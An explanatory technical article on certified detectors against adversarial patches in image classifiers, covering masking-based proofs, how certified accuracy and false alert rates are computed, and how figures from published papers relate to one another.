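# Certified detection of adversarial patches: measuring clean accuracy, certified accuracy and false alerts

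## What does a certified patch detector do?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial patch is a small region of the picture whose pixel values an attacker has chosen to make the classifier return a wrong label. In the physical world it may be a sticker on a road sign or a pattern on a pair of glasses. Huang, Ma and Li (2021), in *PatchCensor*, credit Tom Brown and colleagues with the first demonstration, in 2017. McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, attacked an undefended classifier of clothing pictures with 5×5-pixel patches, about 3% of each picture, and could force a label picked beforehand on half of the 300 pictures.

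Many defences rely on rules of thumb about what patches look like, and they work less well against an attacker who knows the rule. *ViP*, by Li, Zhang and Xie, states that the reported accuracy of such defences under attack on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from about 70% to about 50% once the attacker took the defence into account.

A certified patch detector wraps an ordinary classifier, the base classifier, and runs it many times on copies of the image, each with a different region hidden. It then returns either a label or an alert (the literature also uses "warning"), which means that somebody may have tampered with the image. For some images, one can prove that no patch up to a given size will make the detector return a wrong label without an alert. McCoyd and colleagues built the first detector of this kind.

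### What the attacker may do

A proof needs an exact statement of the attacker's powers, which security researchers call a threat model. The work on certified patch detection shares nearly the same one. The attacker picks one square region, no larger than a fixed size, anywhere in the image, including on top of the object, and sets every pixel inside it to any value. Pixels outside the square stay as they were. In symbols, the attack turns a clean image $x$ into

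$$x' = (1-p) \odot x + p \odot x''$$

where $p$ is a grid with ones inside the square and zeros elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $x''$ is the content of the patch. The attacker chooses both $p$ and $x''$. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *PatchGuard++*, also grant the attacker complete knowledge of the defence and of the network's weights, so nothing in the guarantee depends on secrecy. The attack succeeds if the system returns a wrong label and stays silent.

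The defender needs to know only an upper bound on the size of the patch. A common choice on ImageNet is 2% of the pixels, a square of about 32×32 in an image of 224×224. The guarantee does not cover a larger patch or a second patch elsewhere in the image unless the designer has provided for it. Because the threat model puts no limit on the patch's pixel values, the guarantee also covers accidents. Huang and colleagues point out that it holds for a blurred spot on the camera lens, provided the spot fits inside the square.

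### Masks and the strict agreement rule

Covering the patch with a grey rectangle would remove the attacker's influence on the classification, but the defender does not know where the patch is. The detector therefore masks every place the patch could be, one mask at a time, and records the base classifier's label for each masked copy of the image. These labels are the masked predictions.

The masks have to form a covering set, meaning that for every position the patch could take, at least one mask hides the patch completely. Masks the size of the patch, placed at every possible position, would meet this condition, but Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, count about 40,000 positions for a 24×24 mask on a 224×224 image, and each one requires a run of the network. Designers therefore use somewhat larger masks at wider steps. A few dozen can then be enough, but each mask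 hides more of the object.

Methods also differ in what they mask. McCoyd and colleagues overwrite pixels, Xiang and Mittal blank out part of the network's feature map, and Huang and colleagues make a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of small tiles) ignore some of its tiles. In each case, if a mask hides the whole patch, the masked attacked image is identical to the masked clean image, so the base classifier must give both the same label.

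The strict agreement rule turns this into a detector. If all masked predictions are the same label, return that label. Otherwise raise an alert. (Some versions also require the prediction on the unmasked image to match.)

Suppose nine masks overlap enough that any permitted sticker lies entirely under at least one of them. The table gives the nine masked predictions for two photographs of a 30 km/h sign, before and after an attacker adds a sticker.

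| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A, clean | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | "30" |
| Photograph A, sticker under mask 3 | 80 | 80 | 30 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | alert |
| Photograph B, clean | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | alert |
| Photograph B, sticker under mask 5 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | "80" |

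The classifier classifies photograph A correctly whichever part is missing. An attacker then adds a sticker that only mask 3 hides completely. At least part of the sticker is visible in the other eight copies, so the analysis makes the worst-case assumption that the attacker fully controls all eight predictions. Prediction 3 stays at 30 whatever the attacker does. If the attacker changes even one of the others to 80, the predictions disagree and the detector raises an alert. Otherwise, the output is still 30.

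When mask 5 hides the digits in photograph B, the classifier wrongly predicts 80. On the clean photograph this causes a false alert, an alert on an image that nobody has attacked. It also helps an attacker. A sticker under mask 5 can't change the prediction made with that mask, but that prediction is already wrong, so the attacker only has to make the other eight match it. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows a real example, a photograph of a 50 km/h sign that the classifier labels correctly when nothing is hidden but as 100 km/h under some of the masks. It also shows a patched version on which every masked prediction agrees with the wrong label.

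### The proof

The argument for photograph A holds in general, and Li and colleagues give it as the first theorem of their paper. Write $f_1, \dots, f_n$ for the base classifier applied under each of the $n$ masks. Let $x$ be a clean image on which all masked predictions agree:

$$f_1(x) = f_2(x) = \dots = f_n(x) = a.$$

Let $x'$ be any image that a permitted patch can produce from $x$. Because the masks form a covering set, some mask $i$ hides the patch completely, so $f_i(x') = f_i(x) = a$. If the masked predictions on $x'$ disagree, the detector raises an alert. If they agree, they all equal $f_i(x') = a$, so the attack has not changed the label.

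The proof does not depend on the network's architecture or on simulated attacks. It is conservative because it assumes the attacker controls certain predictions, and a real attacker will often fail to control all of them. McCoyd and colleagues suspect that many of the images they could not certify are safe.

The theorem guarantees that an attack cannot change the label unnoticed, but not that the label is right. If all masked predictions on the clean image agree on a wrong label, the guarantee still holds and the output is still wrong. Zhou and colleagues find that some authors promise to detect every change of label, while others promise to detect every harmful result, meaning every wrong label. The two promises are equivalent for an image that the classifier already gets right. Guaranteeing correctness requires the added condition that the agreed label $a$ is the true label, which only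 someone who knows the true label can check.

### Certification and alerting

The same masked predictions are therefore used in two procedures. The run-time procedure takes an image and returns a label or an alert. The other, which Xiang and Mittal call provable analysis, takes a clean image and its true label and returns yes or no. Under the strict agreement rule, it returns yes if every masked prediction equals the true label.

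Researchers run certification before deployment, on a test set of labelled clean images, and report the share that pass as certified accuracy. The detector raises alerts after deployment, on unlabelled images that may or may not carry a patch. A deployed camera that photographs a sign cannot certify the image, because the image has no label.

An alert or silence is therefore not conclusive for a single image. An alert may come from a patch or from a weak spot like the one in photograph B. Silence may come from a sound image or from the case in the last row of the table. Huang and colleagues attach a "verified" flag to each silent image at run time and write that one can trust the prediction behind it. That is too strong if trust means that the label is correct. The proof shows only that if the image has at most one patch of the permitted size, and all masked predictions agree on a label,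 then the base classifier gives that label to at least one masked copy in which none of the attacker's pixels are visible. If the label is wrong, the classifier has misclassified that copy without seeing the patch, though the attacker may have chosen which copy it was.

Certification measures how often an attacker could cause such mistakes. Huang and colleagues treat the result as a statistical guarantee. For images drawn from the same source as the test set, it estimates the probability that the prediction is correct and that no permitted patch can make it wrong without being detected. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal interpret their own certificates the same way and state that they do not aim to certify individual images in the wild.

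### Detection and recovery

Certified detection guarantees that, under any permitted patch, the system returns the correct label or raises an alert. Certified recovery is stronger because the system must return the correct label for every such patch and cannot raise an alert instead.

Detection is easier than recovery because it only requires noticing that predictions disagree, while recovery requires deciding which one is correct. In the second row of the table, a person can tell that mask 3 gives the right prediction only because they know the sign says 30. A program has only eight predictions of 80 and one of 30, so a majority vote would return the wrong answer. *PatchCleanser*, a recovery method that certifies 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a 2% patch, resolves the disagreement with a second round of masks. It takes each copy whose prediction differs from the majority and applies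 every mask again on top of the first. If the first mask already hides the patch, the predictions stay the same. If the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will hide it and change the prediction, which shows that the copy is unreliable.

Recovery is guaranteed only if the base classifier gives the correct label under every combination of two masks. With 36 masks, detection requires 36 correct predictions. Recovery requires 666, for the 630 pairs of masks and the 36 single masks (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*). Since the 36 are among the 666, every image certified for recovery is also certified for detection with the same masks.

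Saxena and colleagues tested *PatchCleanser* with a normally trained network on small photographs of German traffic signs, and only 1.7% met the larger requirement for certified recovery. Masks at the border of the picture raised the network's error to only about 3%, but the four over the centre, where the digits are, raised it to between 50% and 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs could be certified. Detection is affected too, because a single mask is enough to hide the digits. With an error of 59% under one mask, a detector using the same masks and network could certify at most 41% of the signs. Training the network on doubly masked pictures raised certified recovery to 53.5%, and a larger network trained the same way reached 60.0%. These figures come from 2,000 test images and one training run per setting.

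Huang and colleagues argue that when a patch covers the part of the image that determines its class, recovering the label may be impossible, but raising an alert is still sensible.

There is a limit to how much easier detection can be than robust classification. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that any detector robust to perturbations up to some distance can be turned into a classifier robust up to half that distance, although the construction takes far too much computation to be practical. For patches, the natural counterpart is to turn a detector certified against two patches into a classifier robust to one. Given an image with one patch, the classifier searches through every change a second patch could make and returns the label of any result that raises no alert. One of those changes undoes the first patch, so the search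 finds such a result, and the detector's certificate guarantees that the result's label is correct. Masking methods closely follow this pattern. *PatchCleanser* certifies recovery from one patch when predictions are correct under all pairs of masks, and the strict agreement rule detects two patches under the same condition.

Stronger guarantees require even more masks. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a recovery method that can issue a certificate at run time, for an input that may already carry a patch. It proves that earlier masking-based recovery methods can never do this for an image whose label the patch has changed. The new method must examine copies of the image with up to four masks at once, and it reaches 35.1% on patched ImageNet images for a patch of only 16×16 pixels.

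The easier guarantee is useful in practice only if someone or something can act on an alert. Xiang and Mittal give the example of a car that alerts the driver and hands back control. *PatchCleanser*, their later paper with Mahloujifar, uses the same example as an objection, because an attacker can force a detector to alert every time and a fully autonomous car has no driver to take over.

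## What does certified accuracy guarantee at a given patch size?

In certified detection, certified accuracy is the percentage of test images for which researchers can prove that any permitted patch leads to the correct label or to an alert. It depends on the test set, the network, the masks and the largest patch the designer allows for, so it means little without the patch size.

### Formula and computation

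Take a test set $S$ of clean images $x$ with true labels $y$. Write $f(x)$ for the base classifier's label for the whole image and $f_i(x)$ for its label under mask $i$. Let $v(x)=1$ if the image passes certification. Zhou and colleagues define

$$\text{certified accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in S : f(x)=y \text{ and } v(x)=1\}|}{|S|}$$

Under the strict agreement rule, $v(x)=1$ when $f_1(x),\dots,f_n(x)$ all equal $y$. The computation then runs as follows.

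1. Fix the largest patch size the guarantee should cover.
2. Build a covering set of masks for that size.
3. For each test image, run the base classifier on the whole image and on every masked copy.
4. Count the image if all of these labels equal the true label.
5. Divide the count by the number of all test images, including those the classifier gets wrong when nothing is hidden.

The procedure takes 1.85 million runs of the network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using the 36 masks from Zhou and colleagues. At the 155 milliseconds per image they measured, that is a little over two hours.

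Because of step 5, certified accuracy can never exceed undefended accuracy. It can be much lower, because a single wrong masked prediction prevents an image from being certified. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of images under each of 36 masks. At most 99% of images can be certified if the same ones fail under every mask, but only 64% can if different ones fail under each.

Certified accuracy at a fixed patch size also depends on the choice of masks. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) shows this for certified recovery, which requires the network to classify the image correctly under every pair of masks. Its best training method certifies 57.7% of ImageNet images with nine masks of 100×100 pixels and 62.3% with 36 masks of 69×69 pixels, both against a patch covering 3% of the image. The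 smaller masks do better because they hide less of the object, which outweighs the need for more correct predictions.

### Reading the percentage

Saha and colleagues describe a recovery method's certified accuracy as a lower bound on the accuracy of the system's answers under attack. For a detector, it is a lower bound only on the share of images for which no attacker can get a wrong label past the detector. Huang and colleagues certify 67.2% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, but their detector might raise an alert on every one of those images under attack.

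A detector that alerts on everything would meet this condition for every image, so certified accuracy needs to be reported with a false alert rate. The strict agreement rule excludes such a detector, because it certifies an image only if the clean version triggers no alert.

Each certificate applies only to the test image it was computed for, and certified accuracy on the test set is an estimate for new images from the same source. For a certified accuracy of 67.2%, the 95% interval from sampling error is about ±0.4 points with 50,000 test images and about ±4 points with 500. Whether the images seen in use resemble the test images is a larger uncertainty, and a bigger test set from the same source doesn't reduce it.

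The percentage is also a lower bound on the share of test images that are safe, because the proof assumes the attacker controls every prediction whose mask does not fully hide the patch. In practice, some masks leave only a sliver of the patch visible, and a single pattern of pixels has to produce the same wrong label on every masked copy where any of the patch shows.

Sometimes a single patch pattern is enough to evade the detector on an uncertified picture. Huang and colleagues show a picture of a mud turtle for which 69 predictions were "mud turtle" and 53 were "terrapin", another kind of turtle. After they added a patch, all 122 predictions were "terrapin" and the detector raised no alert. The clean picture had failed certification, so it does not count towards certified accuracy.

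The share of uncertified images that are vulnerable depends on the dataset. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 images from each of three datasets, with 80 random starts per image and 150 steps per start, and counted a success whenever a wrong label passed the strict agreement rule. With a 32-pixel patch, the attack succeeded on almost all of the uncertified ImageNet images, so the certified accuracy of 69.3% on the full test set is close to the true share of safe images. On German traffic signs, the attack succeeded on only somewhat more than a quarter of the uncertified images, so the share of safe signs may be well above the certified 74.3%. However, the attack used the base classifier's gradients and did not account for the detector, so a better attack might succeed more often.

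### Detecting all harm or all changes

The two promises that Zhou and colleagues distinguish, to detect every harmful result or every change of label, lead to different certification tests. For the first, an image passes if every masked prediction equals the true label:

$$f_1(x)=\dots=f_n(x)=y.$$

Zhou and colleagues call this detecting all the harm, and they place McCoyd and colleagues and Xiang and Mittal in this camp. For the second, the masked predictions have to equal the model's own label for the whole image:

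$$f_1(x)=\dots=f_n(x)=f(x).$$

Zhou and colleagues call this detecting all the changes and attribute it to Huang and colleagues and to Li and colleagues.

To see the difference, take three photographs of a 30 km/h sign and a detector with nine masks.

| Photograph | Whole image | Nine masked copies | All harm | All changes | Counts towards certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | all 30 | passes | passes | yes |
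| C | 80 | all 80 | fails | passes | no |
| D | 80 | all 30 | passes | fails | no |

Photograph C is the problem case, because the model misreads it unanimously and the all-changes definition still certifies it. The guarantee holds, since nobody can turn the "80" into a "100" without an alert. But an attacker who wants the car to read 80 doesn't need to do anything, and the detector stays silent. Cases like photograph D are rare. Zhou and colleagues found one among the 8,751 ImageNet images that their main network misclassified.

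Certified accuracy is the same under both definitions, because the formula also requires $f(x)=y$ and only photograph A meets all the conditions. The definitions give different results when a paper reports the share of images that pass the all-changes test, whether or not the prediction is right. At a 2% patch, Huang and colleagues verify 73.5% of ImageNet images, and 67.2% are both verified and correct. The 6.3-point difference consists of images like C. It shrinks from 8.3 points at a 0.5% patch to 2.0 points at 25%, because larger masks break up agreement on a wrong label faster than agreement on the right one. On traffic signs, the difference at a 2% patch is only 0.4 points.

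Zhou and colleagues object that the all-changes definition underestimates the attacker, who may know the true label and be content with an error the model already makes. Huang and colleagues had already argued that such errors come from an imperfect classifier and that no attacker influences them. Both points are correct. Photograph C is irrelevant to measuring how much damage a sticker can add, but it matters to anyone who has to rely on silent outputs, for whom 67.2% is the relevant figure.

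### How papers state patch size

Papers give the size of a patch either as the side of a square in pixels or as a percentage of the image's area. Percentages make patch sizes comparable across datasets. A 5×5 patch on a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image covers 25 of 1,024 pixels, or 2.4%. A 32×32 patch on an ImageNet image scaled to 224×224 covers 1,024 of 50,176 pixels, or 2.0%.

Researchers often enlarge small images to 224×224 before classifying them, which increases the number of pixels in a patch but not the percentage of the image it covers. Zhou and colleagues do this with CIFAR-100, a sister dataset of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and certify against a 35×35 patch, which is the old 5×5 patch with each side multiplied by seven. The two patches are not quite equivalent if the attacker edits the small original, because the interpolation used in enlarging mixes neighbouring pixels and spreads the patch's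 influence beyond the 35×35 square.

Patch size is given as a percentage of the whole image, regardless of how much of the image the object fills. Huang and colleagues tested how this affects certified accuracy by shrinking each CIFAR-10 picture inside its 32×32 frame, padding the rest, and retraining, while keeping the patch at 5×5 pixels (2.4% of the frame). They certified 88.9% of images at full size, but 66.6% when the picture was shrunk to 20×20, where the same patch can cover 6% of it. Undefended accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 96.7%. Two certified accuracies at 2.4% can therefore describe attacks that cover quite different shares of the object.

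### Patches and tokens

Vision transformers add a rounding effect, because the detector can hide only whole tiles, called tokens. A common design uses tokens of 16×16 pixels, 14 along each side of a 224×224 image. The designer needs to know the largest number of tokens a patch can touch.

Consider one side of the patch, $p$ pixels long. It touches the most tokens when its first pixel is the last pixel of some token. The remaining $p-1$ pixels then run into the following tokens, which gives at most

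$$n = \left\lceil \frac{p-1}{16} \right\rceil + 1$$

tokens per side, the formula that Li and colleagues use. (Huang and colleagues use $\lceil p/16\rceil+1$, which is one token too cautious when $p$ is one more than a multiple of 16 and otherwise the same.) The detector slides a mask of $n\times n$ tokens over the grid in steps of one token, which makes $(14-n+1)^2$ masks.

| Patch side on 224×224 | Exact share of image | Usual name | Tokens per side, at most | Masks |
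|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.6% | | 2 | 169 |
| 24 | 1.1% | 1% | 3 | 144 |
| 32 | 2.0% | 2% | 3 | 144 |
| 35 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 4 | 121 |
| 40 | 3.2% | 3% | 4 | 121 |

Patches of 24 and 32 pixels both need masks of 3×3 tokens, so the detector runs the same 144 masked copies and must produce the same result for both. This is why Li and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 74.56% for patches covering either 1% or 2% of the image, then 70.9% at 3%. The accuracy at 1% is already reduced by using masks large enough to protect against patches of up to 33 pixels.

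Huang and colleagues note that the certified accuracy of such a detector falls in steps as the patch grows and stays constant between them. The popular 32-pixel patch is just below the size at which accuracy drops, so testing at that size makes token-based detectors look slightly better. At 34 pixels, or 2.3% of the image, the masks would have to grow to 4×4 tokens. The 35-pixel equivalent of the CIFAR patch is also on this lower step. Larger tokens make the steps wider. With 32-pixel tokens, a detector designed for a 47-pixel patch would have only the certified accuracy it has for patches of about 64 pixels.

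### Larger patches, other shapes, several patches

A certificate for one patch size also covers all smaller patches, because a mask that hides the larger square also hides any smaller square within it. It does not extend to larger patches, because once a patch is too big for any mask to hide completely, the attacker may influence every prediction, leaving none that the proof can rely on.

A certificate for a square patch also covers any patch that fits inside the square. A certificate for 32×32 pixels covers a round sticker 30 pixels across, but not a strip two pixels high across the full width of the image, although the strip takes up only 0.9% of the area. Zhou and colleagues tested masks for long rectangles on 5,000 ImageNet images, using a detector that also alerts when the network has low confidence in a masked prediction. With patches covering 1% of the image in total, certified accuracy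 was 82.0% for one square, 81.1% for a rectangle of any proportions and 80.2% for two squares. False alerts increased more, from 47.1% of correctly classified clean images for one square to 55.6% for the rectangle and 61.2% for two squares.

Two patches may lie far apart, so a small mask may not hide both. Li and colleagues, who gave the first certified results for this attack on ImageNet, use one large mask that can wrap around the edges of the image, treating the left edge as joined to the right and the top as joined to the bottom. A row of 14 tokens then forms a ring, on which two patches start at most seven tokens apart, going the shorter way round. If each patch touches $n$ tokens per side, a stretch of $n+7$ tokens contains both. The same holds for the columns. Some square window of $(n+7)\times(n+7)$ tokens, in one of 196 positions, therefore hides both patches, and the proof for a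 single patch applies unchanged.

The windows are very large. The table gives certified accuracy for three transformers that Li and colleagues used without further training: a standard one (ViT), one trained on more heavily altered images (DeiT), and one first trained to reconstruct images with most tokens missing (MAE). Their undefended accuracies are similar, at 81.8%, 81.9% and 83.66%.

| Tokens per side, each patch | Largest patch side (pixels) | Share of image hidden | ViT | DeiT | MAE |
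|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 41% | 22.2% | 35.5% | 42.0% |
| 3 | 33 | 51% | 12.5% | 26.4% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 49 | 62% | 4.3% | 16.6% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 65 | 73% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 14.1% |
| 6 | 81 | 86% | 0.03% | 0.4% | 4.8% |

In the top row, the MAE model certifies 42.0% of images, nearly twice as many as the standard model, which is consistent with MAE's training on incomplete pictures. That is still only half of its undefended accuracy, although the two patches together cover at most 1.2% of the image. Against a single patch that covers a quarter of the image, the same model certifies 53.4%. The mask for the large patch hides 64 tokens, while the window for the two small ones hides 81. In the bottom row, the network has to recognise the object from 27 of the 196 tokens, wherever the window falls.

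Much of this loss comes from using one window for both patches. A detector could instead apply two small masks at once, in every combination. *PatchCleanser* certifies 62.1% of ImageNet images for recovery from one 2% patch, and these images also meet the condition for detecting two. A strict detector with the same masks and network would therefore certify 62.1% of images against two such patches, compared with 33.3% for the wrapped window. Part of the gap may arise because the *PatchCleanser* network was trained on masked images. The detector would need 666 runs per image instead of 196, and 7,806 for three patches with the same 36 masks.

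## How are correct answers and false alerts counted on clean images?

Most images that a detector receives in ordinary use carry no patch, but the detector can still return a wrong label or raise a false alert on them. To count both kinds of failure, testers run the detector on labelled clean images and record whether the base classifier labels each whole image correctly and whether the detector raises an alert. The detector withholds the label when it raises an alert, but testers can still compare the base classifier's label with the true one.

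The two facts sort a test set into four groups. Here is an invented set of 1,000 clean images.

| | Silent | Alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Wrong label | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

### The metrics

Each metric for clean images divides one of these counts, or a sum of them, by a total.

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended accuracy | (700 + 100) / 1,000 | 80% |
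| Clean accuracy without false alert | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| False alert rate, over all images | (100 + 120) / 1,000 | 22% |
| False alert rate, over correctly classified images | 100 / 800 | 12.5% |
| Accuracy among silent images | 700 / 780 | 89.7% |

Undefended accuracy measures only the base classifier, without masks or alerts, so it stays at 80% however often the detector alerts. Clean accuracy without false alert is the share of images for which a user gets a correct answer. Papers use the name "clean accuracy" for both. McCoyd and colleagues count an image only if the label is right and the detector treats the image as benign, which would give 70% here. Huang and colleagues ignore alerts and would report 80%, and they warn in a footnote that earlier work on detection used another definition. They write that their detector has the same clean accuracy as an unprotected transformer, but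 this follows from their definition and is not evidence of how the detector behaves.

The two false alert rates differ in whether they count the 120 images that have a wrong label and raise an alert. These alerts are false because nobody attacked the images, but each one also stops a wrong label from being used. Zhou and colleagues compute the rate over correctly classified images only, because an alert on one of those makes the system spend effort on an answer it could have used. People who have to respond to the alerts, such as a driver who takes over the car, need the rate over all images, since an alert on a misread sign takes as much of their attention as any other.

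Converting between the alert rate on correctly classified images and the rate on all clean images requires knowing how often misclassified images raise alerts. In the invented set, 12.5% of correctly classified images and 60% of misclassified images raise alerts, so the overall rate is 0.8 × 12.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 22%.

Accuracy among silent images treats the detector as a classifier that can abstain. Huang and colleagues compare it to selective prediction, which studies networks that can reject an input. The invented detector gives an answer for 78% of images, and 89.7% of those answers are correct, whereas the base classifier answers for every image and is correct on 80%. If the detector's 220 alerts had fallen on randomly chosen images, about 176 would have been on correctly classified images and 44 on misclassified ones, and accuracy among the remaining images would still be 80%. The detector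 does better because it alerts on 60% of the misclassified images and only 12.5% of the correctly classified ones.

Real detectors show the same pattern. With the strict agreement rule, a patch of 2% of the image and a transformer of the MAE type, Zhou and colleagues found these four groups on ImageNet:

| | Silent | Alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 69.3% | 13.2% | 82.5% |
| Wrong label | 6.6% | 10.9% | 17.5% |
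| Total | 75.9% | 24.1% | 100% |

The detector alerts on 62% of the misclassified images and 16% of the correctly classified ones, which raises accuracy from 82.5% over all images to 91.3% over those without an alert. Masking part of an image is more likely to change the prediction if the network already misclassified the full image. The other 38% of misclassified images get no alert. Zhou and colleagues call this share the false silent ratio, and in the invented set it is 80 / 200, or 40%.

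### Certified accuracy under the strict agreement rule

In the ImageNet table, the detector classifies 69.3% of images correctly without raising an alert. This is also the certified accuracy that Zhou and colleagues report for it. The two figures are equal for any detector that follows the strict agreement rule.

Take the version of the rule that includes the whole image, which Zhou and colleagues state in *MRCert*. The detector stays silent when every masked prediction equals $f(x)$, and the answer is correct when $f(x)=y$. An image is therefore both silent and correct exactly when

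$$f_1(x)=f_2(x)=\dots=f_n(x)=f(x)=y,$$

and this is the condition for counting an image towards certified accuracy. In the invented set, a strict detector has a certified accuracy of 70%, and nobody needs to run a separate test to find it.

Undefended accuracy $A$ is the share of images classified correctly, and certified accuracy $C$ is the share classified correctly without an alert. The difference, $A-C$, is therefore the share classified correctly but with a false alert. Dividing by $A$ gives the share of correctly classified images that raise a false alert, $(A-C)/A$. For the invented set, false alerts occur on 80% − 70% = 10% of all images, or 10 / 80 = 12.5% of the correctly classified ones.

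The wrong images can add anything from nothing to their full share of $100\%-A$. If the detector is silent on every wrong image, the total false alert rate is $A-C$. If it alerts on every one of them, the total is $(A-C)+(100\%-A)$, which is $100\%-C$. Hence

$$A-C \;\le\; \text{false alert rate over all images} \;\le\; 100\%-C.$$

In the invented set the bounds are 10% and 30%, and the actual rate is 22%. The bounds are useful because many papers report $A$ and $C$ but no false alert rate. They differ by $100\%-A$, the base classifier's error rate, so a more accurate classifier gives a narrower range. Zhou and colleagues' figures for the strict rule, all with the MAE network, give the following bounds.

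| Test set | $A$ | $C$ | Least possible false alert rate | Greatest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.5% | 69.3% | 13.2% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.2% | 75.0% | 15.2% | 25.0% |
| German traffic signs | 97.5% | 74.3% | 23.2% | 25.7% |

A detector can raise many false alerts even when its undefended classifier is highly accurate. The traffic sign classifier makes the fewest errors, but the detector built on it raises the most alerts on correctly classified images, at 23.2% of the test set compared with 13.2% on ImageNet. The classifier can recognize a whole sign and still misclassify it when one of the masks hides its digits.

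The same subtraction shows how false alerts increase when a detector guards against larger patches. Li and colleagues' network labels 83.7% of whole ImageNet images correctly, whatever the patch size. They certify 77.7% of images against patches up to 17 pixels wide, 74.6% at 33 pixels, 62.9% at 81 pixels and 53.4% at 113 pixels, where the patch covers about a quarter of the image. Correctly labeled images that raise a false alert therefore grow from 6.0% of the test set to 9.1%, 20.8% and 30.3%. At 113 pixels, the detector raises an alert on more than a third of the images its network labels correctly, even when there is no attacker, because it applies large masks to every image.

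For a strict detector, these correct images with alerts are exactly the correct images without a certificate. As with photograph B, the mask that causes the false alert also gives an attacker a place to hide a patch. If a better network removes the false alert on one of these images, that image also becomes certified.

### Recovering the four groups from published figures

A third figure about the images without an alert gives the exact alert rate instead of bounds. Huang and colleagues verify 73.5% of ImageNet images at a 2% patch. Their detector raises no alert on these images, so it alerts on the other 26.5%. The undefended accuracy of 81.8% and certified accuracy of 67.2% would only have placed the alert rate between 14.6% and 32.8%. By subtraction, 14.6% of test images are classified correctly with an alert, 6.3% are misclassified without an alert and 11.9% are misclassified with one.

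Accuracy among silent images can serve as the third figure too. Under the strict rule, the correct silent images are the certified ones, so accuracy among silent images, $Q$, is $C$ divided by the share of silent images. Turning this round gives

$$\text{false alert rate over all images} = 1-\frac{C}{Q}.$$

Huang and colleagues' experiment with shrunken CIFAR-10 pictures shows why $Q$ should not be reported alone. Between the full-size pictures and the smallest ones, certified accuracy fell from 88.9% to 66.6%, but $Q$, the accuracy among silent images, fell only from 99.83% to 99.75%. The formula gives false alert rates of 11.0% and 33.3%. A reader who saw only $Q$ would conclude that shrinking the object had almost no effect.

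The accuracy among silent images is measured on clean images only and carries no guarantee under attack. Suppose an attacker puts a patch on each of the 1,000 invented images. The proof covers only the 700 certified ones, so in the worst case the other 300 all end up silent with a wrong label. If the attacker also manages to force alerts on all 700, every silent answer is wrong and the accuracy among silent images drops from 89.7% to zero. The certificate does limit the share of all images that can get a wrong label without an alert, here to at most 30%. Huang and colleagues call the set of silent images the "trust domain", a name that fits the clean test set better than a set the attacker has helped to select.

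### What the identity assumes

Certified accuracy equals clean accuracy without false alert only if certified images are also classified correctly when nothing is hidden. Zhou and colleagues' formula for certified accuracy requires this, but another paper might count every image whose masked predictions all equal the true label, without checking the unmasked prediction. That count would include photograph D, the sign that the classifier misclassifies only when nothing is hidden. Including it would add to $C$ but not to $A$, making $A-C$ slightly too small.

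On ImageNet the effect is negligible. Zhou and colleagues found one such image with the MAE network and nine with a ResNet, an older type of network. Nine images in 50,000 shift the percentage by 0.02 points. Such images are probably rare because, if one object in the picture misleads the classifier, most of the masks leave that object visible, so the classifier usually gets those masked copies wrong too.

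The version of the strict rule in Li and colleagues' theorem ignores the unmasked image and returns whatever label the masked copies agree on. The detector therefore labels photograph D correctly without an alert, although undefended accuracy counts it as an error. Conversely, the classifier may label an image correctly when it is unmasked but give it the same wrong label under every mask. The detector then returns the wrong label without an alert, so $A-C$ includes an image that is not a false alert. This should also be rare, because the classifier would have to need the entire picture to label it correctly, but it is more plausible with very large masks.

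Certification and alerting must use the same network and masks. If an engineer certifies a test set with 36 masks and then runs the detector with nine larger ones to save time, the certified accuracy no longer gives the false alert rate of the deployed detector.

### Two meanings of "the gap"

To reduce false alerts, some detectors relax the strict rule and ignore masked predictions with low confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that the classifier gives each label. In Xiang and Mittal's rule, a masked prediction can trigger an alert only if its confidence is above a threshold, so raising the threshold leads to fewer alerts. The certificate then requires every masked prediction to have a confidence above the threshold as well as being correct.

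A speed-limit sign shows why the extra demand is needed. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and all nine masked copies of a clean 30 km/h sign are classified as 30, but mask 5 covers most of the digits and the confidence under it is only 0.6. All the predictions agree, so the detector returns 30 without an alert. Now an attacker puts a sticker under mask 5 that changes the prediction to 80 on the whole image and the other eight copies. The copy under mask 5 is still classified as 30 with confidence 0.6, because the mask hides the sticker. Under the strict rule, this one disagreement would cause an alert. With the threshold it doesn't count, and the detector returns 80 without an alert.

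The clean sign is thus correct and silent but not certified, a combination that cannot occur under the strict rule. Write $B$ for clean accuracy without false alert. With the threshold,

$$C \le B \le A,$$

and the distance between undefended and certified accuracy has two parts:

$$A-C=(A-B)+(B-C).$$

$A-B$ consists of correctly classified images that raise a false alert. $B-C$ consists of images that are classified correctly without an alert but for which the proof fails. A strict detector has $B=C$, so all of $A-C$ is false alerts.

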